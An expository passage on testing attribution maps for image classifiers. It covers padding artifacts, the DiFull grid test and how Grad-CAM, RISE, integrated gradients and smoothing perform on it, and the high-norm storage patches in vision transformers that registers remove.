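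The padding is there for every photograph the network classifies, so these border responses are part of its normal operation. A map that shows them can be an accurate record of the calculation, and removing the padding would change the network. But not every bright border is evidence for the answer. A simple way to check what caused a mark is to move the contents of the photograph a few pixels. A mark caused by the picture should move with it, while one caused by the padding should stay at the edge. Changing the contents of the photograph's border would then test whether the answer depends on them.

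### Pixels that cannot reach the output

Planted cues show whether a method finds what the network uses. The DiFull test, from Rao, Böhle and Schiele's *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, checks whether a method highlights something the network can't use. It arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid but passes each through the network separately and gives each its own classifier. The score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any highlight on them must be wrong.

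Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that only detects features resembling the class would highlight both, although just one can affect the score.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and gradient × input were almost perfect at excluding disconnected pixels, because the derivative with respect to such a pixel is exactly zero. The speckle in a gradient map therefore can't come from pixels with no path to the output. But this is a low standard, since in an ordinary network nearly every pixel has such a path.

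Grad-CAM failed by highlighting both copies of the class. It calculates the derivative of the score at each position in an internal layer, averages these derivatives over all positions, and multiplies the layer's activations by that average. A single channel with four positions is enough to show the problem:

| Position | Activation | Derivative | Grad-CAM (average derivative 0.25) | Product at each position |
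|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Averaging the derivatives over all positions gives credit to the bottom right photograph, which has no influence. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own derivative, avoids this error. The error appears when the network treats positions differently. In an ordinary network that averages its last layer over the whole image before classifying it, the derivatives are equal at every position, so averaging them does no harm.

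RISE also assigned some importance to disconnected photographs. This can happen when a pixel that doesn't affect the score appears in the same random masks as one that does. About half of the RISE maps located the right photograph well, and the rest were noisy. The noise is definitely an error in the map, because the network computed the score without access to the disconnected photographs.

Rao and colleagues used the same grids to test smoothing. In another version of the test, the network processes the whole grid at once, and a good map should put most of its positive score on the photograph of the chosen class. The scores from ordinary integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall outside that photograph as inside it. After heavy blurring, integrated gradients located the photograph better than Grad-CAM did. But blurring also made the results on DiFull slightly worse, because it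 spread some of the score across the boundary onto disconnected photographs, where highlights are certainly false.

The benefit of smoothing also depended on the network's design. Blurring gradient × input helped with VGG11 but not with ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres values on zero and can thereby scramble the signs of the contributions. A blur adds up positive and negative contributions, so it helps only if their signs are meaningful. When the researchers tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped.

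DiFull can prove that a highlight on the wrong photograph is false. Its major limitation for the dispute about artifacts is that it can't show whether individual specks on the right photograph are false, because all of those pixels could have influenced the answer.

### Patches that store information about the whole image

The pixels at a given place in a photograph may not matter to the network even when the corresponding position inside it does. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) describes an example. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image by a list of numbers. In large transformers, a few patches have lists with a far greater norm, or overall size, than the rest. These patches tend to lie in plain background, such as an empty sky, and appear as isolated bright spots in maps of the network's features or attention.

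Darcet and colleagues found that the network uses these spots, even though they look like errors. The high-norm patches hold less information about their own part of the image than ordinary patches do, and more about the image as a whole. The network appears to use patches that would otherwise add little to store information.

An invented network with two patches shows how such a spot can matter without being evidence. Let $p_1$ be the evidence in a patch that shows a dog and $p_2$ the evidence in a patch of sky. An early layer copies the dog's evidence into the internal value at the sky's position, and the final layer reads only that value:

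$$v_2=p_1,\qquad S=v_2$$

The derivative of the score with respect to $v_2$ is 1, so a map of this internal layer highlights the sky. The derivative with respect to the sky's pixels is 0, and the derivative with respect to the dog's is 1, so a map traced back to the photograph highlights the dog. Both maps are correct, but they describe different parts of the calculation. Someone who lays the first map over the photograph and concludes that the network used the sky to recognise the dog has misread the map.

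The two possibilities are easy to tell apart in principle. If the patch is only storage, replacing the sky in the photograph should have little effect on the answer, while erasing the stored values inside the network should have a much larger effect.

Darcet and colleagues removed the spots by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which take part in the calculation but don't correspond to any part of the image. A network trained with registers stores its general information there, and its feature and attention maps become much smoother. Maps that display only the image patches no longer show that storage, though the network still uses it. In a network without registers, a filter that keeps only unusually strong values, like Ayyar and colleagues', could keep the storage patches and discard the ones that show the object.
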